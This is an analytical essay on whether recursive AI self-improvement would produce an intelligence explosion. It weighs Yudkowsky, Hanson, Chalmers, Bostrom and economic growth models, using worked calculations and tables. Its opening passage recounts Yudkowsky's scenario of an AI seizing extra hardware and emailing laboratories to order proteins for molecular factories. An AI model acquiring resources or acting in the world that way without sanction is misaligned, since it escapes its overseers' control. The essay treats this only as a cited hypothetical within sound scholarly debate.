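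The "intelligence explosion" needs a k well above 1 and a short delay. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI rewrites its software or takes over much more hardware, and becomes clever enough to predict protein structures. It orders custom proteins from laboratories by email and uses them to build molecular factories, which make faster processors.

### What human evolution shows

Yudkowsky rejects the fizzle mainly because of human evolution. If each equal gain in intelligence had taken ten times as much selection as the one before, the growth of intelligence should have slowed almost to a stop. In his example, *Homo erectus* came 3.2 million years after *Australopithecus*, and modern humans came 1.8 million years after *Homo erectus*. If those two steps were equal gains, the tenfold increase means the second should have taken 32 million years.

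Yudkowsky himself raises the objection that the steps may not be equal, since biologists did not choose the species names to mark equal gains in intelligence. He replies that brain size rose over time in a roughly straight line, or slightly faster, and that other evidence, such as tools and campfires, shows a similar pattern. He also argues that if returns had fallen steeply, humans would have close rivals, because the leading species would have slowed down while others caught up. Only humans have reached the Moon, whereas none of the millions of poisonous species is far ahead of the rest.

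A more serious difficulty is that selection for intelligence probably became stronger as hominids competed more with their brains, so recent gains might have taken much more selection than one would infer from the dates. Yudkowsky answers with two results from population genetics. A mutation with a fitness advantage s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and in a population of N the spread takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. With an advantage of 3 percent and a population of 100,000, the probability is 6 percent and the spread takes 768 generations. With an advantage of 0.3 percent, the probability is 0.6 percent and the spread takes 7,675 generations. So if the benefits of each mutation had kept shrinking, brains would hardly have evolved.

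This limits how far the benefit to survival and reproduction can have fallen, but that benefit is not quite the same as the gain in ability. Yudkowsky allows that small differences in intelligence might have brought outsized rewards, for example if people competed for the cleverest mates. An AI working on its own code would not get these extra rewards.

Yudkowsky makes a related argument from brain size. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. When a mutation made the brain more efficient, a smaller brain could have done the same thinking and left more energy for other uses, such as the immune system. Brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have been more beneficial than those other uses of the energy. In a similar effect, which economists call the Jevons paradox, more efficient lighting can lead people to use so much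 more light that they spend more on it in total.

But humans and chimpanzees probably differ mostly in how their brains work, so comparing them is a poor way to judge what extra size alone would bring. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, and Yudkowsky accepts that the returns may have levelled off in very recent evolution.

All this is good evidence against steeply logarithmic returns up to the human level, but weaker evidence for an explosion. Suppose that intelligence rose in proportion to accumulated selection, and that a mind then took over the job of improving itself. Its intelligence would grow exponentially, as in Kurzweil's model with p = 1, but we can't tell from the fossils how fast. Growth faster than exponential would need returns better than linear, and Yudkowsky concedes that stronger selection, rather than such returns, may explain why the brain-size curve bends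 upwards. The result also depends on how intelligence is measured. If research ability rises faster than brain volume, which seems plausible given how much more humans achieve than chimpanzees, returns in research ability could be better than linear.

The fossil record also ends at the human level. Yudkowsky expects improvement to continue beyond it because he sees no reason why minds should suddenly get harder to improve at that point. He adds that psychologists have found human thinking to be far from ideally designed, and that most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. This makes a sudden jump in difficulty at the human level unlikely, but it does not rule out a gradual rise.

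### The reinvestment that people never had

Yudkowsky's other main reason is that an AI could use its gains to improve its own mind. Farming, science and computers all made people more productive, but nobody could use the gains to enlarge their brain, speed up its neurons or improve its basic algorithms. An AI could do the equivalent of all three, so Yudkowsky expects its growth curve to be well above the human one and does not think that past growth rates set a limit.

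He compares this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 warning about relying on statistical patterns when their causes change. The United States had a regular trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the Federal Reserve tried to moderate inflation. When it stopped trying, people changed their expectations and the old pattern broke down. Similarly, a curve for chips that human engineers design might not describe chips that machines design.

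A calculation illustrates his point. Suppose human researchers double computer speeds every 18 months. If the researchers then run on those computers, the next doubling takes 9 months and the one after that takes 4.5. The doubling times add up to 36 months, at which point speed is infinite. Yudkowsky does not believe these numbers, but he does think progress would accelerate. He once asked Kurzweil why Kurzweil's chart stayed on the same trend after computers had become a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil seemed to suggest that better chips might get harder to design at the same rate as the designers improved. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match.

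The calculation assumes that a constant research staff produced the historical trend, but Intel spent exponentially more on each generation of chips. If each doubling takes one and a half times as many researcher-years as the last, the doublings take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, and the series adds up to 72 months. If each takes twice as many, every doubling takes 18 months. Yudkowsky notes that computing power doubled faster than Intel's investment did, which implies a factor below two. The comparison is rough, since Intel also drew on discoveries made elsewhere.

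People have also reinvested more than this argument suggests. They could not improve their brains, but they trained more researchers and used each generation of computers to design the next, so past growth already includes part of the feedback. How much an AI would add depends on what better minds can do that more people and better tools cannot.

### Gains that happen only once

Yudkowsky takes seriously the objection that humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees by crossing thresholds that can be crossed only once. On this view, once people could speak and write, knowledge built up from one generation to the next, and a cleverer machine would not get that benefit again. He works through several rounds of argument about this, including the possibility that going from not accumulating knowledge to accumulating it at 1 percent of the possible efficiency might matter far more than going from 1 percent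 to 99 percent.

He replies that every improvement is a one-time gain, because nobody can invent the steam engine twice, and that there is no good reason to expect improvements to end with humans. Machines could cross thresholds that people cannot. They might copy a complete skill from one mind to another, expand onto new hardware or rewrite their own code. He is more doubtful about a similar claim, that humans can already understand anything understandable, since many people try to learn linear algebra and fail.

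He is probably right that some large gains remain. But an intelligence explosion also requires each gain to come soon after the last and to help find the next, and a list of possible gains doesn't show that this will happen. Kurzweil's argument about paradigms has the same problem.

### Faster minds and more minds

Yudkowsky thinks that adding minds brings the smallest returns, making them larger or faster brings more, and improving their design brings the most. Vinge made a similar distinction in 1993, when he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would reach any human insight.

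Faster thinking helps because discoveries have to happen in order. Nobody could invent the transistor until someone had discovered electricity, and hiring more people does little to shorten the sequence. Neurons fire at most about two hundred times a second. Yudkowsky calculates that physics would allow thinking at least a million times faster, which would fit a year of thought into 31 seconds.

Faster thinking does not by itself make experiments run faster. If thinking takes up 80 percent of a project's time and experiments the other 20, infinitely fast thinking makes the project only five times as fast. Yudkowsky accepts that equipment already limits particle physics and astronomy. But he points out that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that researchers' time is the scarcer resource in most fields. He adds that an AI would invest in faster instruments once slow ones were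 limiting its progress, though he grants that building them could take long enough to slow the process, as delayed neutrons do in the reactor.

He expects this delay to be fairly short because a superintelligence could infer a great deal from existing data. His main example is protein structure. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a specialised AI system, largely solved the problem of predicting the structures of single proteins, but molecular factories have not followed. This does not refute his scenario, in which a superhuman mind also designs the proteins, but predicting structures was evidently only a small part of the work.

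Yudkowsky agrees with the sceptics that adding scientists has brought disappointing returns, but disagrees about why. He thinks science scales "ludicrously poorly" with more scientists, and that this is a major reason why the world did not change more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. Sceptics blame problems getting harder, which, if true, would slow AI researchers too. Yudkowsky mostly blames human institutions and the need to pass on knowledge through speech and years of schooling. In the growth law, his explanation corresponds to a low λ, the return to added effort, and the sceptics' to a high β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

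Yudkowsky illustrates this with a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. The team had no way to copy the best player's skill to every member, which machines could have done. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions during the game, and added a note that this substantially weakens the evidence.

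The two explanations lead to very different forecasts, because copying skills between machines could raise λ but would not change β. Both explanations are consistent with slow progress despite a growing number of scientists. A better test would be whether percentage growth slowed in a field where research effort stayed constant, because a low λ alone would not cause that slowdown. Yudkowsky does not run this test, and says that the sociology of science is not really his field.

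He also suspects that, after accounting for these inefficiencies, a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to match what civilisation applies to the relevant problems. The leading AI research companies now spend far more than what counted as moderate funding in 2013.

### Hanson's reply: thousands of small insights

Hanson challenged this argument in a 2008 exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The book begins with an imaginary company, UberTool, which owns a set of tools that help to improve one another and plans to keep the improvements secret until it can dominate most industries. Hanson accepts that sets of tools sometimes improve together very quickly, but he says these bursts usually run out soon, and that no more than three in history have substantially changed the growth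 rate of the world economy.

Hanson's real example is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. As far as Hanson can tell, the tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson explains that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. A single team would therefore reach diminishing returns much sooner than the economy as a whole. Hanson asks why a small team of AIs would do any better.

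In the comments, Yudkowsky answered with "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for it or changes how it works. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. The reply has some force, because a tool that makes a tenth of a team's work instantaneous lets the team build the next one only about 11 percent faster, whereas an AI that did all the design work would gain from every improvement. Hanson still did not see why AIs would build on their successes more than human teams with tools do.

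Engelbart's failure is fairly weak evidence about machines that could replace the whole team. Hanson's point about small insights is stronger, because an AI project might still depend on what thousands of other people learn by building and using things. That would make it hard for one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world, but it would not prevent very fast growth across the economy. Hanson himself expects such growth. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, he used the earlier transitions to animal brains, humans, farming and industry to estimate that the next one would bring a doubling time of a week to a month.

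## Chalmers and Bostrom: an explosion follows only if returns hold up

In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers added a premise that Good's argument lacked, about the size of each improvement, and described how it could be false. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expressed the same problem as an equation in which further improvement can become easier or harder. Both philosophers take an intelligence explosion seriously, but they say it depends on returns holding up, and neither had much direct evidence that returns would.

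### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers expects people to build human-level AI within centuries, AI more intelligent than any human within decades after that, and superintelligence within a few more decades. By superintelligence he means a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allows for "defeaters", such as a war or a decision to stop, that would keep people or machines from using their abilities.

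The early steps of the argument need only modest progress. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it too, and programmers can improve almost any program once they have it. Superintelligence requires a long series of improvements, so the argument could fail at that step if returns diminish.

Suppose people build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves. Being better at design, it should be able to build something better than people could. Chalmers assumes that the improvement is at least proportionate, so the machine can build a successor at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so can each machine after it. He calls this assumption the proportionality thesis. In symbols, let G(x) be the intelligence of a system x and G′(x) the intelligence of the best system that x can design. Whenever a is more intelligent than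 b, the thesis requires

G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b)

The thesis has to hold only until systems reach superintelligence, and only for one type of system. If superintelligence means a hundredfold gain, steady improvements of 10 percent reach it in 49 generations. The thesis could also be about an ability other than intelligence, such as programming, as long as better programmers can create still better programmers and programming ability correlates with other abilities that people care about.

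The thesis doesn't specify how long each generation takes. If every generation took two years, 49 of them would take 98 years, which is too long for a step that is supposed to happen within decades. Chalmers therefore adds a separate premise that later systems will run on much faster hardware. In his most extreme example, each machine is twice as fast as the last and 10 percent more intelligent. If the first generation takes two years, infinitely many generations fit into four years, much as in Yudkowsky's calculation about computer speeds. Chalmers accepts that physics rules this out, but thinks machines could still get far beyond human ability before reaching the limits.

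He also admits that the thesis depends on how one measures intelligence. On a logarithmic scale, steady 10 percent gains become equal additions, so the percentage gains shrink towards zero even though the machines are the same. He restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence. This rules out few measures, because hardly anyone has an intuition about whether a machine is 40 or 60 percent more intelligent than Einstein. Ord thinks the problem is still open, and that even researchers who agreed on how to rank AI systems would not know what numbers to give them.

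### How fast the gains can shrink

Chalmers says the best way to resist his argument is probably to deny the proportionality thesis. In his example of diminishing returns, a 10 percent increase in intelligence leads to a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. He does not calculate the total, but intelligence levels off about 21 percent above the starting point, with most of the gain in the first four generations. The table compares this example with gains that shrink more slowly.

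| Change in the gain each generation | First three gains | Highest level, relative to the start | Generations to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10%, 10%, 10% | No limit | 49 |
| Shrinks by 2 percent | 10%, 9.8%, 9.6% | 131 | 144 |
| Shrinks by 5 percent | 10%, 9.5%, 9.0% | 7 | Never |
| Halves | 10%, 5%, 2.5% | 1.21 | Never |

So the thesis can be slightly false without much harm to the conclusion, but there is little room. With a first gain of 10 percent, each later gain can be only about 2 percent smaller than the one before if machines are ever to become a hundred times as intelligent. With a first gain of 50 percent, each can be about 9 percent smaller.

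Gains can also shrink without the total levelling off. Ord notes that if a system adds 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on to its ability, it eventually passes every finite level. But such growth can be far too slow to matter. If the percentage gains fell in the same way, from 10% to 5% to 3.3% to 2.5%, intelligence would take more than 600 generations to double and about 6 × 10^19 generations to rise a hundredfold.

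Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of three "structural obstacles" to an intelligence explosion. Another is that humans may already be close to the upper limit of intelligence. He thinks this would be a surprising coincidence, since evolution would have to have reached the limit only recently. The third is that humans may not be quite intelligent enough to build anything more intelligent than themselves. He doubts this too, because people can already write programs and simulate physical systems. But he thinks an explosion is more likely to fail because people or machines decide not to build the next system than because they can't.

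### Turing and the average human

Chalmers has two reasons for expecting the thesis to hold. He thinks a 10 percent gain in the relevant abilities would probably lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, and so to a next gain of well over 10 percent. He also says the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed "nothing of importance".

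Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Sceptics can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall later. He also accuses Chalmers of switching between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer. Talking only about design ability doesn't help either, because it's not clear that Turing's machines could design anything, or that his advantage over an average person was small.

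These objections seem right, and they leave the thesis with very little support. Thorstad goes slightly too far when he says that one observation can't show that high growth will continue indefinitely, because Chalmers needs it to continue for only a few dozen generations. But one early example can't show that either. To use the table, we would need to know whether gains shrink by 2 percent or 5 percent per generation, and we can't learn that from the Turing example.

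The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to the article, and Chalmers answered them in 2012 in *The Singularity: A Reply*. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had come close to doing so, objecting that if each increase is exponentially smaller than the last, the series reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument defines every step as an increase of at least a fixed size, so McDermott would have to show that such steps run out. This reply is logically correct, but it doesn't settle whether the steps run out, which is what the two disagree about.

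Chalmers thought the steps might continue because more intelligent systems would keep finding new methods. He did not expect any single method to lead all the way to superintelligence. In the original article he had contrasted "hill-climbing", making small improvements to an existing design, with "hill-leaping", in which a designer sees a better and quite different kind of system and builds that instead. Hill-leaping resembles Kurzweil's idea that one paradigm replaces another, and is open to the same doubt.

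His fallback was that even if minds stopped getting cleverer soon after the human level, they could become faster and more numerous. He imagined a system that did in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years, and thought it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog. With the same number of minds, the system would have to run about 160 million times as fast, which is 27 doublings of speed. Thorstad's figures imply that the number of transistors on the best chips doubled 25 times between 1972 and 2022. So the fallback needs returns to hold up, in hardware or in making software run faster, for about as many doublings as there were in those fifty years.

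Chalmers ended this part of his reply with a parody suggested by a teacher in one of his audiences. A "superteacher" teaches better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, causing a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen. One likely reason is that a teacher who is 10 percent better does not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and even if that worked at first, the limits of the brain would bring diminishing returns. Chalmers says defenders of the original argument can reply that designing AI is different. They would need to give evidence for that, because the two arguments have the same form.

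### Bostrom's recalcitrance

Bostrom's equation is

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, adjusted for the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit, so diminishing returns mean rising recalcitrance. Bostrom says diminishing returns are common, but he thinks recalcitrance can also fall. A jigsaw puzzle, for example, is easy at first, when you place the corners and edges, then harder in the middle, and easy again when only a few pieces are left.

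He expects diminishing returns on most routes to greater intelligence that do not involve machines. Better diets do little for people who already eat well, and education probably has diminishing returns too. Genetic selection would become harder once parents had used the best existing gene variants. He thinks the vast effort people put into making organisations work better raises humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of percent a year.

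Bostrom is more optimistic about machines that have reached roughly the human level. If the first such machine is a detailed copy of a human brain, most of the difficulty will have been in scanning the brain, and programmers could then improve the copy by changing its software. He expects these improvements to get harder again after a while. If the machine is some other kind of AI, a single missing insight may have been holding it back, or its general reasoning may have improved unnoticed until it overtook the specialised methods it had used before. It might also have a lot left to learn from reading. Bostrom imagines a machine that understands text only as well as a ten-year-old but reads so fast that it masters the Library of Congress within weeks. Its owners could also buy more hardware, and he estimates that a million dollars would scale up a program that runs on one personal computer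 by a factor of thousands.

Thorstad finds some of these improvements plausible but sees no reason to think they would continue for long enough. He points out that humanity already has the contents of the Library of Congress, and that this has helped us only to a limited extent. In his view, the missing insight and the sudden success of general reasoning merely restate the hope that an explosion will happen. In *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one participant similarly wrote that the gains from unread text and unused hardware can happen only once, and that AI developers had probably used them up already.

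This looks right about text, since AI companies now train their systems on much of the public internet long before those systems can do everything a person can. It is less clearly right about hardware. Bostrom warned that the first human-level AI might need expensive supercomputers that its owners could not cheaply add to, and today's leading systems are closer to this than to a program on a personal computer. But the computers that train a system can usually run many copies of it afterwards. A one-off gain could also be important if it were large enough. On Chalmers's definition, a hundredfold gain would already amount to superintelligence, even if no further gains followed.

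Bostrom's case rests on rising optimization power as well as low recalcitrance. He expects optimization power to rise at first because a promising system attracts money and researchers. Later the system reaches what he calls the crossover, where it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. From then on, every gain in intelligence adds to the effort that produces the next one. He concludes that the transition to superintelligence could take minutes to years even if recalcitrance is constant or rises slightly, although he can't rule out decades or centuries.

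### Eighteen months or two thousand years

Bostrom illustrates the equation with a system that doubles in intelligence every 18 months while people do all the work of improving it. He assumes that the people put in a constant effort. To keep doubling, the system has to gain twice as many units in each period as in the last, so recalcitrance must fall in proportion to 1/I, where I is intelligence. At the crossover the system adds as much effort as the people do. If we set I to 1 at that point, growth follows

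dI/dt = k · (1 + I) · I, with k = ln 2 / 18 per month

The 1 in the brackets is the people's effort, the I next to it is the system's own effort, and the last I comes from falling recalcitrance. The solution is

I = e^(kt) / (2 − e^(kt))

Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom says recalcitrance would stop falling this way before then, at the latest when the system neared physical limits. He also mentions constant recalcitrance, which leads to exponential growth, but does not calculate how long that would take in this example.

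The table does so, and also includes three other assumptions. Only the first row is Bostrom's. The other rows keep the rest of his example the same, including recalcitrance at the crossover.

| Recalcitrance after the crossover | Effort per doubling, relative to the last | First doubling | Thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | 1.00 | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Falls as 1/√I | 1.41 | 8.8 months | 3.3 years |
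| Constant | 2.00 | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| Rises as √I | 2.83 | 12.7 months | 129 years |
| Rises as I | 4.00 | 15.4 months | 2,100 years |

The first doubling takes only about twice as long in the last row as in the first, but a thousandfold gain takes more than a thousand times as long. Someone who watched a system double once after the crossover would therefore have little idea which row described it, especially if they had to guess how much effort was involved.

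Constant recalcitrance already includes considerable diminishing returns, because each unit of intelligence takes the same effort and so each doubling takes twice as much as the one before. In the growth law with λ = 1, this corresponds to β = 1, while Bostrom's own example corresponds to β = 0, where ideas do not get harder to find. When the system does nearly all the work, its percentage growth rate rises if recalcitrance falls with intelligence and drops if recalcitrance rises. Constant recalcitrance is the border between these two cases, where r = 1.

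This makes Bostrom's remark about slightly rising recalcitrance hard to assess. If recalcitrance rises with the square root of intelligence, a thousandfold gain takes 129 years, which he would call a slow transition. He could reply that growth might start much faster, since he thinks software could double in seconds in some scenarios. The times in the table all shrink in proportion to the initial doubling time. If it were 18 days instead of 18 months, a thousandfold gain would take a little over five months with constant recalcitrance, but still about 70 years if recalcitrance rose in proportion to intelligence.

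The equation also assumes that the system can use each gain immediately. Ord shows that when improvements come in separate rounds, growth can't become infinite at any finite date unless the length of the rounds shrinks towards zero fast enough. Suppose Bostrom's system gets a new version every three months. After 18 months it is only about six times as intelligent as at the crossover, and it takes 30 months to become more than a thousand times as intelligent. Growth is still extremely fast, and its percentage rate still rises, so regular delays make much less difference than rising recalcitrance does.

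### The effort behind Moore's law

Bostrom says that doubling every 18 months with constant effort would be roughly in line with Moore's law combined with progress in software. Thorstad objects that the effort behind Moore's law was not constant, since the research needed to double a chip's capacity rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He adds that intelligence has grown much more slowly than hardware. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, in which case Bostrom's model would not produce even exponential growth.

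Bostrom had partly anticipated this in an endnote. He accepts that Moore's law looks slower after adjusting for the growth in people and money involved. He suggests that performance per unit of input may still have doubled every 18 months if one includes better software, but he gives no figures.

The growing effort also weakens the model less than it seems to. Thorstad measures the effort needed for a doubling, whereas recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so the effort per doubling rose by about 14 percent each time. That rate falls between the first two rows of the table, where growth still explodes. Bostrom was wrong to assume constant effort, but his conclusion would still hold if intelligence rose in step with chip capacity.

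Thorstad's other point, that intelligence does not rise in proportion to hardware, could matter much more. If each doubling of hardware added the same amount of intelligence, each gain would take about 14 percent more effort than the last. Recalcitrance would then rise exponentially with intelligence, which is worse than anything in the table.

Which of these is closer to the truth depends on what I stands for. In Bostrom's example it is also the amount of design effort that the system contributes, and he says in another endnote that the system's most important ability is doing design work on itself. Twice as much hardware can run twice as many copies of the same program, so design work could roughly double even if no copy became any cleverer. Thorstad's evidence from chess ratings and weather forecasts concerns how well one program does one task, so it is weak evidence about how much design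 work many copies could do. But the copies would duplicate some of one another's work and would have to wait for factories to build new chips, so growth would be slower than Bostrom's equation implies, even if its assumption about recalcitrance is correct.

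## Growth modellers: diminishing returns are assumed and outpaced

Chalmers's and Bostrom's conclusions depend on how quickly improvement gets harder, but neither had a good estimate of that rate. Several later authors include this rising difficulty in their equations and still derive explosive growth. In their models, progress leads to more research, which more than offsets the difficulty. The mechanism goes back to a 1985 model that has no term for diminishing returns.

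### Solomonoff's machine researchers

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of machine learning, wanted to know what would happen once a machine could do the work of a computer scientist. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) used two equations:

dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending on machine researchers, and A is set so that a community of constant size doubles x every four years. As computing gets cheaper, the same budget buys more machine researchers, who make computing cheaper still.

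With R at 0.1, the first year's budget buys machines equal to about a tenth of the human community, and c becomes infinite after 11 years. Cutting the budget by 90% only roughly doubles the wait. Solomonoff said that an infinity like this usually shows where equations stop being valid, but he thought a hundredfold increase within the 11 years was very likely.

The second equation assumes that a community of a given size makes the same percentage improvement every year, however far computing has advanced. Solomonoff knew that past improvement had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He expected enough new ones for several more orders of magnitude of improvement. Beyond that, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

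His result holds under a somewhat weaker assumption. If we multiply the right-hand side of the second equation by x^(−β), so that improvements get harder as computing advances, the community still becomes infinite at a finite date as long as β is below 1. Thorstad's figures for chips imply a β of about 0.2, which lengthens the wait for a hundredfold increase from 11 years to 14. With β = 1 the wait is 36 years, and with β = 2 it is about 80. So the result still holds with the diminishing returns seen in chips, provided that cheap computing is all a machine researcher needs and that the factories keep up.

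### An economy that reinvests in everything

Solomonoff assumed constant spending, but a growing economy can also spend more on research. The economist David Roodman studied this larger loop in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), fitting a model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. In the model, the economy's growth rate depends on its size and on random shocks. In the best fit, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent, leaving aside a constant term for depreciation. If the pattern continued, output would become infinite, with 2047 as the median date.

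Roodman does not expect this to happen, but he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. He also reports, in a plain-language account for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, that the model underestimates growth in the nineteenth century and overestimates it since 1990. The recent error is more worrying for a forecast, because it may mean that the old pattern has ended.

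The account also includes a simple example of the feedback. Suppose an economy has one unit of technology and one unit of everything else it needs, such as workers, machines and skills. Its output is the product of the two numbers. It invests enough to add one unit to each, so output quadruples from 1 to 4. With four times the output, it can add four units to each. It then has six of each, and output grows ninefold to 36.

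In this example, a unit of output always produces the same amount of technology. Roodman's full model allows for ideas getting harder to find by multiplying that amount by A^φ, where A is the level of technology and φ is negative. He infers a φ of about −3 from American data for 1930 to 2015. Using that value in the simple example gives outputs of 1, 4, 15, 73 and 488. Growth slows slightly in the second round, from a factor of 4 to 3.75, then speeds up to factors of 4.8 and 6.7.

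Growth recovers because only technology has diminishing returns. Doubling all the other inputs doubles output, so reinvesting in them is enough to keep the economy growing at a constant rate. Any improvement in technology, however expensive, then raises that rate.

Fixed natural resources make this harder, because doubling everything else no longer quite doubles output. In Roodman's main illustration, doing so multiplies output by 1.87. Even so, he finds that constant output is unstable for any φ above −9. His estimate of φ = −3 corresponds to β = 4 in the growth law, where each doubling of technology takes 16 times as much research as the last. At φ = −9, it would take about 1,000 times as much.

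An unstable economy need not explode soon, or at all. Roodman simulated two economies that began with almost identical stocks of technology, capital and skills. One nearly stagnated for a long time before exploding, while the other, which began with about 0.3 percent less, fell into a poverty trap. When he added natural resources that the economy could use up, the explosion turned into a collapse. His result shows that diminishing returns to research only weakly restrain growth when output is reinvested in every input, but it gives little indication of when growth would explode.

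Standard growth models avoid the explosion because of their assumptions. The economist Robert Solow assumed that technology and the labour force grow at fixed rates, whatever happens to output, and those rates limit growth in the rest of the economy. Roodman argues that steady growth appears in such models only because the modeller has assumed it.

### Why researchers have to be something output can buy

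For labour, though, Solow's assumption now looks more realistic than Roodman's. Through most of history, more food meant more people, and more people had more ideas. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated that pattern to an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026, apparently as a joke. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved. As countries got richer, families had fewer children, so higher output stopped producing more researchers.

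Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, argued in a 2021 report that AI could restore the old feedback, because a company can buy more computers and run more copies of a system that does research. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes his conclusions. Davidson defined explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30 percent a year, and tentatively gave it a 30 percent probability this century, conditional on sufficiently advanced AI. He also pointed out that accelerating growth is hard to avoid in these models even when ideas get harder to find.

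Erdil and Besiroglu state the condition as a sum. Let a be the number of times output doubles when the economy doubles every input it can buy, with technology held constant. Doubling investment in research eventually doubles technology r times. Growth accelerates if

a + r > 1

They take r to be about 0.32 for the American economy as a whole. The table applies their condition to several cases. The first row uses the capital share of 0.3 that they assume elsewhere in the paper.

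| What output can buy | a | r | a + r | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines but not workers | 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.62 | Does not accelerate |
| Machines and AI workers | 1 | 0.32 | 1.32 | Accelerates |
| The same, with a tenth of production depending on fixed resources | 0.9 | 0.32 | 1.22 | Accelerates |
| The same, with φ at Roodman's limit of −9 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 1.00 | Borderline |

Ideas are equally hard to find in the first two rows. The difference comes from replacing workers with AI, which lets the economy reinvest in labour as well as machines. This is why the result holds with r far below 1, but it also means the result depends heavily on the assumption about AI. If AI could replace only some workers and the rest remained essential, a would be lower, and growth would not accelerate if a were below 0.68.

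Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument involves no technological progress, so falling research productivity can't affect it. They suppose that an AI worker needs as much computing as a human brain, which they put at 10^15 operations per second. Hardware that fast cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. If such a worker were as productive as an average American, and the economy saved 20 percent of its output, the economy could build AI workers and machines fast enough to grow at a constant rate of 30 percent a year.

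The figure for the brain's computing is very uncertain. If it were ten times higher, the economy would have to save all its output to grow that fast at 2023 prices. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots and the effect of huge demand on chip prices. However, hardware prices had been halving about every two and a half years, which would make such growth easier.

Their third argument doesn't depend on feedback either. If AI automated 90 percent of tasks, people could concentrate on the rest, and output would rise a hundredfold under one plausible assumption about how easily tasks can substitute for one another. Output would grow 58 percent a year if this took ten years, but less than 5 percent a year if it took a century, so a slow rollout would prevent explosive growth without changing the final gain.

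Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warn against high confidence, partly because the forecast uses economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. Their caution seems right, because although the calculation in the table is simple, nobody has observed an economy where a is close to 1.

### Better software on the same chips

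An explosion across the whole economy needs factories, power stations and robots. The research organisation Forethought has studied a smaller loop that needs none of them. In its *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson suppose that AI systems can do every task in AI research, and that the stock of chips then stays fixed. That leaves only software to improve, including training methods, data and the tools built around a model. Since the loop can't add any other input, a is zero, and r alone has to exceed 1.

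In early 2025, the computers that trained a leading AI system could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards, and Forethought expected this AI workforce to reach many millions within a few years. It estimated that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months, and guessed that the new workforce might cut the doubling time to a month or two. But the first systems might each be much less useful than a human expert. If each needed thousands of seconds to match one second of expert thought, ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people.

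Whether progress keeps speeding up after that first jump depends on how quickly research gets harder. In Forethought's example, each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers writing papers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If each takes only one and a half times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

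Forethought calculates r from the total research done so far, so each doubling lasts 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes a month. With r = 3, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and the whole infinite series takes under three months. With r = 0.7, they take 41, 55 and 74 days. Even in this fizzle, software improves about thirtyfold in ten months, which Forethought thinks is perhaps similar to the recent yearly growth in AI capacity from hardware, spending and software combined.

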